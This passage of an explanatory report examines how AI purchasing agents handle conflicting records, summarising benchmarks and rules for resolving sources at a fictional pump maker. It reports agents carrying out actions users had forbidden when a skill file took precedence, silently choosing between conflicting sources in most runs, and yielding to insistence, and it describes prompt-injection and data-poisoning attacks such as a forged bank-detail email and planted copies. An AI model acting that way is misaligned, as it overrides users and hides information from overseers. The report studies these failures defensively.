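No study cited here measured this risk in companies, but Li and colleagues found that errors spread among several flight websites that took their data from one another. One group of four sites gave the same values, and only 53% of those values were correct. Taking the most common value for each flight gave the right answer 86.4% of the time. This rose to 92.7% when the researchers kept only one site from each such group, because copied errors no longer outnumbered correct values. These errors were accidental, but a deliberate falsehood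 at the original site would have spread the same way.

Keeping more records helps only if they are independent and the agent checks them against each other. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of corrupting any one record. If the agent places an order when any one of three independent records supports it, the attacker's chance of success rises to 27% (1 − 0.9³). If all three must support the order, the chance falls to 0.1% (0.1³), but an honest error in any of them can also block a necessary order. Three copies of the ERP figure would add no protection, because changing the original changes them all.

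The objection is therefore a reason to keep independent evidence alongside designated records. The pump maker can make the ERP system authoritative for stock, restrict who may change it, and store warehouse counts where an attacker with access to the ERP system cannot alter them. If the warehouse system instead overwrites the ERP figure after every count, an attacker can change the official record by entering a false count.

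### When the agent replaces the person who knew

Someone also has to be responsible for each record. McKinsey recommends a single point of accountability for each area of data. At the pump maker, the purchasing department agreed the delivery time with the supplier, planners use it, and the IT department runs the system that stores it. Each assumed that correcting the 10-day figure was another department's job.

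The wrong ERP figure did little harm while an experienced buyer ordered the seals, because the buyer added six days to it. The seals arrived on time, so managers had no reason to suspect the figure. When an agent takes over the ordering, it uses the figure without adding the six days. The first sign of the error may be a stopped production line, and the company may blame the agent for an entry that had been wrong for months.

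The shops in these studies also rely on employees to question the records. Managers at the British grocer can change the orders its system generates. dm encourages staff to count items that seem unlikely to last until the next delivery, or whose stock is unusually high.

Software can do some of this work. dm's system already produces a daily list of suspicious items, such as those with negative stock or no sales for longer than expected. DeHoratius and colleagues found that the best methods for choosing items to count uncovered more than twice as many errors as random selection, and over eight times as many items that had run out without the system registering it. But a rule based on past sales cannot detect that a supplier has moved to another plant.

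*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how much information an agent needs to choose between similar records. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, and one employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out which of several similar tables to use. Column names and past queries were not enough for the company's agent to answer questions about this data reliably, so OpenAI also gave it experts' notes on known problems, the code that produces the tables, internal messages and documents, and corrections saved from earlier conversations. A daily process identifies who owns each important table and which other tables resemble it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*.

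In one example, an employee asked why use of a product feature had fallen in December. The agent traced the drop to a fault in data collection that began on 13 November. The old record had gone empty, and a newer one later became the source of truth. Someone who looked only at the old record would have concluded that customers had lost interest.

Xu and colleagues do not report how often the agent chooses the right table. An agent that answers questions can also do less damage than one that places orders. If a request is unclear and the user does not reply, OpenAI's agent makes a reasonable assumption, such as a period of seven or 30 days, and an employee can correct it after reading the answer. A purchasing agent that guessed the meaning of "stock" might send the order before anyone could correct the guess.

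A written correction such as "add six days to this supplier's delivery time" gives the agent some of the buyer's knowledge. Like the agent's other stored notes, it needs a named author and someone responsible for checking that it is still correct.

Much of what experienced employees know is not written down. The pump maker could look for it by comparing a buyer's past orders with the orders that the ERP figures alone would have produced. If the buyer regularly reordered seals at 370 when the ERP figures implied 250, someone should ask why before the buyer leaves.

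## How agents behave when records conflict

To handle a conflict such as the pump maker's two stock figures, 400 seals in the ERP system and 260 in the warehouse count, an agent needs three abilities:

- Noticing: it reads both figures and recognises that they conflict.
- Resolving: it works out which figure applies, for example by checking whether some of the seals still await inspection.
- Holding back: if nothing in the records explains the difference, it asks for a recount before ordering.

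An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. A program that always uses the latest record will often choose correctly without noticing any conflict, and an agent that notices every conflict may still guess when it should ask.

### Noticing a conflict

In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured only whether agents notice conflicting records. They used 11 due diligence tasks, in which an agent reads a company's documents and reports any warning signs. Without telling the agents, the researchers planted 73 conflicts by changing a number in some documents but not others, so that two files might give different revenue for the same year. An agent succeeded if its report flagged the discrepancy and described the difference accurately.

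GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice. Agents working alone read both conflicting figures in 50.2% of cases but flagged only 16.2% of the conflicts. They may have noticed some conflicts but considered them too minor to report. Each task also had a spending limit, so agents might have read more of the documents with a larger budget.

Agents read more of the conflicting figures when they divided the work, but they flagged fewer of the conflicts. When a lead agent had to delegate all the reading to worker agents, the team read both figures in 68.7% of cases but flagged the conflict in only 13.2%. The workers passed on both figures for only about a third of the pairs they had read between them. When a single worker read both figures, the team flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a lone agent on the same conflicts. When different workers read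 them, the team flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for a lone agent. The best overall rate, 24.2%, came when the lead agent could choose whether to delegate.

The pump maker could have the same problem if one agent reads the ERP system, another reads the warehouse counts, and each sends the purchasing agent a summary. Either summary can be accurate and still leave out the number that would have revealed the conflict.

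### Choosing the right record

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) mainly measures how well agents resolve conflicts. It simulates 30 office projects containing 7,140 records in total, with content drawn from public papers and reports. In each project, fictional colleagues share results, discover mistakes and send corrections by message, email, slide or report. The old versions stay in the files, as they usually do in real companies.

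Of the 1,613 questions, 212 concern conflicts between sources and another 212 concern values that changed over time. A further 87 have no answer in the records, which tests a form of holding back. For each question, a search program picks the 10 or 50 records that seem most relevant, and the model answers from those. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best overall score of the ten models:

| Type of question | Correct with 10 records | Correct with 50 records |
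|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between sources | 36.3% | 55.2% |
| Values that changed over time | 32.5% | 56.1% |
| Questions without an answer | 65.5% | 72.4% |
| All questions | 52.6% | 68.0% |

Retrieving more records helps because a model cannot use a correction it never receives. For example, an agent that retrieves the ERP figure for the seals but not the warehouse count cannot detect that the two conflict. Answering a question about conflicting sources required 2.2 records on average. Across all answerable questions, the search found 41.3% of the necessary records when it returned 10 records, 57.0% when it returned 50 and 64.8% when it returned 100.

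Even with 100 records, the search missed about a third of what the models needed. Larger searches also return more outdated versions, and models can pick the wrong one. In one project, a revised memo corrected the number of interviews from 43 to 34 and added a new row with a value of 23, while another record still listed 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34. Both numbers were in the revised memo, so finding the right document did not ensure a correct answer. In another case, a model correctly gave the current deadline but repeated it when asked for the previous one.

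Some models got worse with more records. The small Qwen3.5-2B's overall score fell from 25.0% to 22.2% when the search returned 100 records instead of 50. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the best model at recognising unanswerable questions with 10 records, at 87.4%, but it fell to 74.7% with 50. More records probably make it easier to find something that looks like an answer.

GPT-5.6 Luna graded the answers and was also one of the models tested, so small differences between its scores and those of the other models mean little. The low scores on conflicting records are more reliable, since they were similar for all four commercial models.

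### Checking before acting

An agent does more damage by taking a wrong action than by giving a wrong answer. In *KC-Bench*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents tools and had them deal with a simulated user over several turns. An agent passed only if it detected the conflict and did not disclose or change protected data. In some tasks, it also had to work out which of several records was still valid.

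The 238 tasks cover three settings:

| Setting | Example of a conflict | Lowest score of nine models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world (71 tasks) | A user wants the import tariff on sushi and says that sushi comes from Korea | 7.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 67.6% (MiniMax-M3) |
| Retail customer service (93 tasks) | A customer's email address is in the database under a different name | 11.8% (gpt-oss-120b) | 73.1% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
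| Personal assistant (74 tasks) | A user wants to contact someone on a number marked "Not in Use" | 23.0% (gpt-oss-120b) | 79.7% (Gemini 3 Flash) |

No model did well in every setting. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score as a personal assistant and the lowest on facts about the world, so a company cannot infer how an agent will handle one kind of conflict from how it handles another.

The retail tasks are the closest to purchasing. A similar case at the pump maker would be an email with a real supplier's account number but a different company name. The agents missed mismatches about as often when the two names were completely different as when they were similar, and they were no more careful with simple requests than with complicated ones. Ordinary software can easily check whether two names match exactly, and Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving identity checks to it.

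In the personal assistant tasks, GPT-5.1 worked out that a phone number had expired but used it after the user kept insisting. A purchasing agent that gives way like this could reject a supplier's outdated price and then accept it after repeated emails.

Lyu and colleagues ran each task once. Because every task contains a conflict, the scores don't measure how often an agent would report a conflict between records that agree.

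### When neither source has priority

Sometimes a company gives an agent two legitimate sources without deciding which one takes precedence. Pandey (2026) calls this "epistemic parity" in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*. His benchmark, which has no right answers, records which source an agent follows and whether the agent tells anyone about the conflict.

Pandey ran 52 scenarios repeatedly on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS-20B, completing 1,383 runs in total. The scenarios cover conflicts over facts, output format, procedures and permissions. In one scenario, a stored note says that the user's software runs at an old web address, while a skill file says to install everything at a new one. The user doesn't name an address when asking the agent to start the installation, and a program checks which one the agent uses.

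The models differed widely in which instructions they favored. When a skill file required an action that the user's note prohibited, such as deleting an account, Llama 3.3 70B followed the skill file in 97% of runs, while GPT-OSS-20B obeyed the user's prohibition in 72%.

The order of the texts also affected which one the models followed. In conflicts over procedures, Llama 3.1 8B followed the skill file in 48% of runs when the note came last and in 76% when the skill file came last. All three models followed the skill file more often when it came last in conflicts over procedures and facts, but the two Llama models followed it less often in conflicts over format. A text's position has nothing to do with whether it is correct, and an attacker who knows about such a bias could try to exploit it.

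Pandey then added a general instruction that skill files take precedence. With this instruction, GPT-OSS-20B followed the skill file in 90% of permission conflicts, up from 28%. The instruction did not mention safety, but it led the model to carry out actions that users had forbidden.

Agents rarely reported the conflict. They stopped to ask in 5.9% of runs, mentioned it in another 5.1%, and disclosed nothing in the remaining 89%. Pandey identified warnings by their wording, so he may have missed a few unusual ones, but not in the 63% of runs where the agent carried out the action without writing any text. At the pump maker, an agent that chose between two delivery addresses this way would leave an ordinary purchase order with no sign of the second address.

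These are small or older open-weight models, so the percentages may not apply to the leading ones. The sources are also not always equally convincing. For example, the skill file in the installation scenario includes a statement that the old system is being phased out, which is a good reason to use the new address.

In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) focused on restraint. They wrote 541 cases in which a person's stored memories conflict and nothing in them resolves the conflict. In one case, a written policy and a verbal exception give different rules for an insurance claim, and nobody has confirmed that the exception is valid. A good agent might prepare the documents and ask for written confirmation.

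Even when the five models received all the relevant memories, they were better at recognising conflicts than at adjusting their advice or asking a useful question. When a separate program first extracted the memories from long conversations, it often kept the facts but lost their date, source or context. A purchasing agent could have the same trouble with a note that gives a 16-day delivery time for the seals but omits that the supplier has since moved to another plant. The cases concern personal habits and preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about company records.

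### From noticing a problem to placing an order

A purchasing agent also has to turn what it has noticed into an order of the right size. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), agents managed restocking for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Each week they received stock levels, freight prices, port waiting times and supplier ratings, some of them misleading. Supplier ratings, for example, were always one grade too high. The agents had to infer hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a blocked port, and explain each order in writing.

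Deb and Krishnan compared each agent's costs with those of two conventional programs. An agent scored 0 if it did as well as a simple reorder rule that ignored the warning signs, and 1 if it matched a statistical program that received the same weekly data but also knew the true probability of each problem.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 all identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 down to −0.23, and two of the four did worse than the simple rule. Those two ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had correctly identified a problem, which suggests that they paid too much to protect against shortages. Sending a unit by air cost $15, and sending it by sea cost $4. Other agents recognised a problem but then ordered too little or too late.

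An agent's explanation is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its order. If the pump maker's agent writes that a supplier is probably running late, a manager still has to check whether the agent's order makes sense.

### Different orders from identical records

The Beer Game is a classroom simulation of a supply chain. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory decide how much to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer knows what customers are buying, and deliveries usually take two weeks. Each company pays for the stock it holds and for orders it cannot fill. A small change in customer demand often causes much larger swings in orders further up the chain, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

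Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players with AI agents. The records in the game do not conflict, so the study tests none of the three abilities. It measures whether agents place consistent orders when nothing else changes. The researchers played the same 25-week game 30 times with each model:

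| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

GPT-5 mini's worst game cost more than twice its average, although every game had the same customers and instructions. The orders varied little at the retailer and much more at the distributor and the factory. They also became less consistent over the weeks, because an unusual order changes the stock that later orders depend on. This happened even when customers bought the same amount every week.

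Long and colleagues found that asking the model for 10 or 100 answers per order and using the most common one did not help smooth out such differences. Repeated sampling reproduced the agents' systematic mistakes, such as ignoring goods that were already on the way.

Further training worked better. The researchers had Qwen-3 4B play groups of practice games with randomly generated demand, then adjusted the model so that it was more likely to make decisions that had led to lower costs than in the other games. In the standard game, which had a different demand pattern, this lowered the average cost by 40% and halved the relative variation.

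In the successful version, Long and colleagues trained one model on the pooled experience of all four positions. When they instead trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no further training. They conclude that training needs cost information from the whole chain. But even in their best version, they judged each decision by the later costs of the company that made it, so shared experience may matter more than a shared goal.

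A spending cap was a much simpler way to reduce the variation. It lowered the untrained Qwen model's average cost by 22% and its relative variation from 26% to 12%, about as much as the training did.

Inconsistent agents can still do better than people on average. Long and colleagues compared the agents with more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Without further training, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% lower than the students', and Qwen's was 77% lower. The results are a better reason to test an agent more than once than to avoid using agents. If the pump maker tests its agent only once, a good month of orders may be luck.

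### Reacting to an uncertain warning

Companies often have to order before they know whether a warning is true. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) adds a port and a typhoon to a version of the Beer Game in November 2026. On day 11, all four companies receive a warning that the port has a 50% chance of closing. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. If the port closes, it stays shut from day 17 to day 19.

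The study measures how strongly agents respond to information that may turn out to be wrong. Customers buy four units a day on average, so a three-day closure cuts off about 12 units. With a 50% chance of closure, the expected shortage is

0.5 × 3 days × 4 units = 6 units

As a benchmark, the researchers used a conventional ordering rule in which only the importer, the one company that receives goods through the port, adds this amount to its target stock. After an update to 70%, the rule led to 14.0 extra units of orders across the whole chain, partly because the factory passed on the importer's demand. The chains run by AI agents mostly ordered more:

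| Model | Extra units ordered by the whole chain after an update to 70% | Average increase in cost from having warnings | Demand patterns in which warnings raised the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 3% | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 4% | 7 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 7% | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 16% | 10 of 10 |

The increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance, but those for Opus and Sonnet were statistically significant. On average, the warnings did not save any of the four chains money even when the port closed.

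Sonnet's chain shows how extra stock can make a shortage worse. The wholesaler ordered more before and during the closure, which emptied the importer's warehouse when the importer could not refill it. The importer's backlog, measured as units owed times days waited, tripled. Sonnet's agents also took little account of goods already on the way, the same mistake Long and colleagues observed.

The agents placed most of the extra orders before the update on day 15 and could not cancel them when the risk fell to 30%. Similarly, if a supplier invents a shortage, the pump maker's agent might buy the seals before another source contradicts the story.

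Joo and colleagues used only ten demand patterns, one wording of the instructions and a low reasoning setting, so other versions of the same agents might react less. Even with the best conventional rule, the warnings cut the chain's cost by only about 1% over 1,000 demand patterns. The test therefore shows the cost of overreacting, but gives little evidence of whether agents could make good use of a more valuable warning.

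### Are the tests realistic?

Invented records can make a test too easy or too hard. The reviewers of KC-Bench removed tasks with more than one conflict or any unintended ambiguity, problems that are common in real company files. But a company can tell its agent which record is authoritative, and Pandey deliberately left this information out of most of his runs.

Conflicts are also much more common in these tests than in ordinary work, so the failure rates are per conflict, not per order. Suppose 5% of the pump maker's orders involve conflicting records and the agent mishandles half of those orders. It would then get 2.5% of all orders wrong, or one a day if it placed 40 orders a day.

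Testing agents in real business software does not always show how they handle incorrect data. *Anchor* (2026) describes ERP-Bench, which has agents do purchasing and production tasks in Odoo, an ERP system that companies use. The benchmark treats the Odoo database as the source of truth when it grades the results. This is a sensible way to check whether an agent enters the right orders, but it cannot show whether the agent would notice a wrong stock figure in Odoo.

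Few of the studies compare agents with people. The Beer Game study does, but the tests of conflicting documents include no human scores. An office worker searching 7,140 records would also miss some corrections.

### Will newer models do better?

Newer models do better at some of these tasks. In the Beer Game, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. The best KC-Bench score on facts about the world rose from 50.7% to 67.6% when Lyu and colleagues added three more recent models.

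There is less evidence that newer models are better at noticing conflicts. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna working alone flagged 17.1% of the planted conflicts and GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 15.8%, a difference of two conflicts out of 146. When the models could choose whether to delegate, the newer one did slightly worse. The typhoon study tested models from late 2026, and three of the four still ordered too much.

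Better reasoning also cannot replace missing information, so even a much better agent would sometimes have to ask for a recount. The evidence on this ability is the weakest of the three. Most of the unanswerable questions in *MMEnterprise-Bench* lack a fact rather than contain two that conflict. Yang and colleagues studied personal memories, and Pandey tested three open-weight models. None of these studies measured how often a purchasing agent stops an order because the company's own records disagree.

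## Rules for choosing between conflicting sources

Without instructions, an agent may simply follow whichever record it read last. A company can give it a better rule, and four are common:

- Designated authority: use the source that the company has chosen for that kind of data.
- Newest wins: use the most recent value.
- Majority: use the value that most sources give.
- Weighting by reliability: give each source more or less weight according to how often it is right.

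Database researchers described these rules long before companies had AI agents. Bleiholder and Naumann (2006), in *Conflict Handling Strategies in an Integrated Information System*, call the first three "trust your friends", "keep up to date" and "cry with the wolves". They also list averaging, which would rarely suit a purchasing agent. Averaging 400 and 260 seals gives 330, a figure found in neither source.

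One system lets users choose a different rule for resolving conflicts in each column of a table, so a company could use one rule for bank accounts and another for delivery dates. Its designers wrote about honest inconsistencies and did not discuss attackers, but an attacker who knows the rule for a column also knows what to forge to get a false value chosen.

### Designated authority for each field

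One rule is to assign each field, such as a price or a bank account, a single authoritative source. The agent uses the value from that source even if every other source disagrees. This works best for data that rarely changes and that the company controls itself.

A supplier's bank account is the clearest case. *Trident* (2026), a security design for AI agents, gives the example of an agent that handles a caterer's email and pays the invoice. An attacker adds a line to the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed. The payment fails because a rule accepts account numbers only from the company's own vendor record, however convincing the email is. No trusted record contains the amount, so the rule takes it from the invoice, up to a cap of $5,000. An attacker who altered the invoice could still inflate the bill up to that cap, but could not collect the money.

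*PolicyGuide* (2026) applies the same idea to what the user says. Before an agent changes anything, a second model labels each value with its source. If a record is the authoritative source for a field, the agent must use the value in that record, even when the user has stated a different one.

The rule fails when the designated source is wrong. The pump maker's ERP system lists 10 days for seal deliveries that take 16, and an agent that follows the rule will keep planning with 10. It may not notice the planner's spreadsheet. Bleiholder and Naumann classify this rule as "conflict avoidance" because it picks a source before comparing the values. This makes the rule fast, but it can miss conflicts. To catch them, the pump maker can have the agent use the designated value but report any source that differs from it.

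To exploit the rule, an attacker has to change the designated record. The easiest way may be to email a clerk in the supplier's name and ask for an update, as fraudsters already do. The protection is therefore only as good as the procedure for changing the record. The pump maker could require a call to a number already on file, and delay the first payment to any new account by a few days.

An attacker could also try to change which source is marked as authoritative. In one task in *Era by Eon* (2026), a test of agents in simulated companies, two sales systems hold different amounts for the same deal. To answer correctly, an agent has to notice a property in the records that identifies the system of record. In a real company, anyone able to edit that property could switch the agent to the other system without changing either amount.

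### Newest wins

The newest value is usually right when a fact changes often and the same well-informed party issues every update. For example, a supplier's latest delivery date for an open order normally replaces the earlier ones.

However, the newest record does not always contain the newest information. Suppose a worker counts 260 seals on Monday, 140 more arrive on Tuesday, and the worker enters Monday's count on Wednesday. The newest record now shows 260, although the factory has 400. To apply the rule properly, the agent needs the date of the count as well as the date of entry.

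The rule also gives the wrong answer to questions about the past, such as some that Lee and colleagues ask agents. If the supplier raises its price from $38 to $42 after the pump maker has ordered, the invoice should still show $38. Some values also expire. Some documents in *Era by Eon* state how long a price holds, so the latest quotation may have lapsed while an older one is still valid.

This is the easiest of the four rules to attack, because a forged update only has to arrive last. If the real supplier sends a correction, the attacker can send another forgery. Where recency is based on the file's date, an insider can bring back an old price without forging anything, by saving the old price list again.

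The pump maker can limit the rule to updates that come from the party entitled to change the field, through a channel that others cannot use. For example, a new delivery date would count if it came through the supplier's account on the portal, but not if it came in an unsigned email. An attacker would then have to take over the supplier's account. If that happened, a limit on how much a value can change without review would reduce the damage.

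### Majority

A majority vote works when sources make their mistakes independently and each is right more often than not. If three people each count the seals correctly 80% of the time, at least two of them will be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

Voting can fail when sources copy from one another. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which five sources list the employers of five researchers. A vote among the first three sources gets four employers right and ties on the fifth. The other two sources copy most of their entries from the least accurate of the three. Counting all five sources makes the vote wrong for three researchers.

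An attacker can produce such copies on purpose. To make an invented seal shortage believable, a dishonest supplier could report it on several trade websites under different names. Each extra page costs almost nothing to publish, and an agent that counts pages will treat each one as independent confirmation. The pump maker should therefore count only sources that it has chosen beforehand and whose data come from different places.

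### Weighting by reliability

Instead of giving every source one vote, an agent can give more weight to sources that are usually right. For a yes-or-no question, there is a simple formula. Let *p* be the probability that a source gives the right answer. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start, and the sources err independently, then

odds in favour of an answer = *p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) × …

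with one factor for each source that supports the answer. Sources that support the other answer go on the other side of the odds. A source with a reliability of 0.5 has a factor of 1 and changes nothing, since it is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose the pump maker's agent is checking whether a shipment of seals has left the supplier's warehouse. The supplier's portal and a freight website both show that it has, and each is right 80% of the time. The carrier's scan record, which is right 95% of the time, shows that it has not.

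- Each 0.8 source has a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the two together give 4 × 4 = 16.
- The carrier's factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19.
- The odds are 16 to 19, so the shipment has probably not left. The chance that it has is 16/35, or about 46%.

If a second freight website, also with a reliability of 0.8, shows that the shipment has left, the odds that it has left become 64 to 19. The probability rises to 77%, which reverses the earlier answer.

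But if both freight websites take their information from the supplier's portal, the three sources count as one, with a factor of 4. The odds are then 4 to 19, which is only a 17% chance that the shipment has left. The formula gives a badly wrong result when an agent mistakes copies for independent sources.

Under the formula, even a very reliable source also gives little protection against planted copies. Three sources with a reliability of 0.8 outweigh one of 0.95. A source of 0.99 has a factor of 99, so an attacker needs four 0.8 sources to outweigh it (4⁴ = 256). A source of 0.999 is ten times less likely to err than one of 0.99, but the attacker needs only one more fake website to outweigh it, for a total of five.

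#### Questions with more than two answers

Dong and colleagues use a more general formula, in which a source's factor is *np*/(1 − *p*) and *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. This is the same as the formula above when *n* is 1. Agreement counts for more as *n* increases, because independent sources are less likely to make the same mistake.

If there are two possible wrong answers, the two 0.8 sources have a combined weight of 8 × 8 = 64 and the 0.95 source has a weight of 38, so the pair now wins without a third source. A stock count has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so two independent counts of exactly 260 are strong evidence.

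This version assumes that wrong answers are scattered at random. In a company, wrong answers often match, for example when two systems copy the same false delivery note. An attacker will also put the same false value in every source they plant.

#### How an attacker earns trust

A source can also exploit the rule by first earning a high reliability score. A supplier that gives the correct delivery date for 99 out of 100 small orders gets a factor of 99, which outweighs the carrier's 19. It can then lie about one large order. The score measures only how often a source was right in the past, when it may have had little to gain from lying.

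The pump maker could keep separate scores for small and large orders, or cap the weight of any source that profits from being believed. Under the cap, a supplier's statement about its own delivery would never outweigh the carrier's scan, however good the supplier's record.

### Truth discovery

To weight its sources, a company has to know how reliable they are. It could check a sample of each source's values by hand. Where that is impractical, it could use truth discovery methods, which estimate the reliability of sources and the truth of their claims together (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015, *A Survey on Truth Discovery*).

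A source is reliable if its claims are true, but the evidence that a claim is true is that reliable sources make it. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes TruthFinder, an early method for getting around this circularity. It scores each claim by the trustworthiness of the sources behind it, then scores each source by its claims, and repeats both steps to update the scores.

#### Detecting copies

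Dong and colleagues also used shared mistakes to detect copying. Two accurate sources will agree on many true values without copying each other, but independent sources seldom make the same error.

Under their formulas, a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time on a question with five possible wrong answers. If they are independent, they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 5 = 0.8%. If one copies 80% of its values from the other, the probability is about 16%. Copying therefore makes a shared mistake 20 times as likely, but a shared correct answer only 1.2 times as likely (77% against 64%).

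The method then reduces the weight of probable copies and repeats the calculation. It has to check for copies from the first round. Otherwise, a false value with many copies wins the first vote and the method marks it as true, so the copiers no longer seem to share any mistakes.

The researchers tested this on 877 online bookstores that listed the authors of 1,263 computer science books. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the covers:

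| Method | Books with the correct list of authors |
|---|---|
| Majority | 71% |
| Weighting by reliability | 79% |
| Discounting copies | 83% |
| Weighting and discounting copies | 87% |
| The same, also counting similar lists as partial support | 89% |

Discounting copies helped more than weighting sources by reliability did. Being copied often was also a poor sign of quality, since a majority vote among the ten bookstores that others seemed to copy most was right for only 58% of the books.

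#### Would this work against an attacker?

The bookstores made careless errors, mostly leaving out authors, and nobody was trying to fool the program. An attacker could make copies that repeat true values everywhere except in the one field that matters. The copies would then share only one mistake, which is little evidence of copying. *SmartMTD* (Fang and Wang, 2017) tries to detect malicious agreement from the relations between sources, and it allows a question to have several true answers.

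These methods need a lot of data. In the bookstore study, only 2,916 of about 385,000 pairs of stores had ten or more books in common. The pump maker has perhaps four sources for its stock of seals. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* adds that the methods are hard to use in practice because of their assumptions and complicated settings.

A company can often do without truth discovery methods for its own systems, since it can find out directly where they get their data. If the IT department knows that the warehouse system copies supplier delivery notes, nobody has to infer the copying from mistakes that appear in both. Truth discovery is more useful for outside sources, such as websites, when the company cannot check where their data comes from.

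### Integrity labels

The odds formula allows for sources being mistaken. An older approach from computer security considers who could have tampered with the data. Kenneth Biba described it for the US Air Force in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The approach gives every program and piece of data an integrity level, based on how much damage someone could do by sabotaging it and how much the company trusts the people behind it.

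In Biba's strict policy, a program may read only data at its own level or higher, and may change only data at its own level or lower. Information can then never flow from a low level to a high one, even through a chain of programs. In another version, the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted data it has read:

new level of program = min(old level of program, level of data)

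A conclusion is no more trustworthy than its least trusted input. *SPA* (2026) applies this principle to AI agents. A summary of an untrusted email is itself untrusted, so an attacker cannot make a false claim count as trusted by having a model rewrite it. *Kairos* (2026) has the company list its trusted sources and treats all other content as untrusted, including any value that combines trusted and untrusted content.

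#### Weak inputs and agreeing sources

This principle applies when a result depends on several different inputs. An order total, for example, depends on both a quantity and a price. If the quantity is right 99% of the time and the price 80%, the total can be right at most about 80% of the time, because an error in either makes the total wrong. The odds formula, in which two agreeing sources, each with a reliability of 0.8, are better than either alone, applies instead when the sources independently answer the same question, so that one can be wrong without the other.

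Labels also protect against planted copies, which the odds leave out. Ten emails from strangers may agree, but one stranger could have written all ten. Labels keep these emails at the lowest level however many there are, whereas enough copies can swing a majority vote.

A value can have a high integrity level and still be wrong, as the 10-day delivery time in the ERP system is. Biba used "integrity" to mean keeping to a standard and made no claim about how good the standard is.

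#### The cost of strict labels

Biba acknowledged that under the low-water mark policy, a program can lose access to the data it needs to change, and that the only remedy is to restart it. He called this "rather disagreeable behavior". The strict policy avoids this problem but puts much of the system's data out of the program's reach.

Either policy would be close to useless for a purchasing agent, which has to read the supplier's price from an outside source. The strict policy would stop it from reading the quotation, while the low-water mark policy would let it read the quotation but then stop it from placing an order in the ERP system. The problem gets worse over a long task, because each decision depends on everything the agent has read so far. *Trident* calls this label creep.

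Biba also proposed a milder version that blocks nothing and only records the lowest level of information that could have affected each piece of data. The pump maker could use this to find every order that relied on an outside email, but only after the agent had placed it.

One compromise in current designs is to keep untrusted text out of the planning model, as CaMeL does. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that the agent puts such text in variables, which the planning model can pass along without reading, so the model's own label does not drop. Another is endorsement, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The pump maker might endorse a quoted price for one order if it came through the supplier's portal and was within 10% of the last price paid.

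*Trident* limits how much information from untrusted text reaches the planning model. A separate model reads the caterer's email and may answer only questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether it contains an invoice and which of three known vendors sent it. These answers have six possible combinations (2 × 3), so an attacker can use them to steer the plan in at most six ways. With four older models, the design completed 54–74% of test tasks under attack, more on average than the other defences in the comparison. An attacker could still cause the wrong vendor to be selected, but a check against the company's own orders would help prevent this.

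### When to ask a person

When no rule gives a clear enough answer, whether the agent should act or ask depends on the cost of an error and the cost of a check. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the probability of being right above which a model should act, assuming the model's estimate of that probability is accurate.

Suppose a wrong stock figure would stop the pump maker's production and cost $40,000, while a reliable recount costs $50. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × $40,000. Asking always costs $50. The two are equal when

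*p* = 1 − 50/40,000 = 0.99875

The agent should therefore act alone only if it is more than 99.875% sure, which is odds of 799 to 1. Two independent sources that agree and are each right 95% of the time give odds of only 361 to 1, so the agent should still ask for the recount. Five independent sources that agree and are each right 80% of the time would be enough (1,024 to 1), but few companies have five independent records of the same fact.

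The threshold is much lower when errors are cheap. If a check costs $50 and a mistake costs $500, the agent can act without checking at 90% confidence. If a mistake costs $40, the check is never worthwhile. Using one threshold for all of a company's decisions would therefore lead to either too many checks or too many expensive mistakes.

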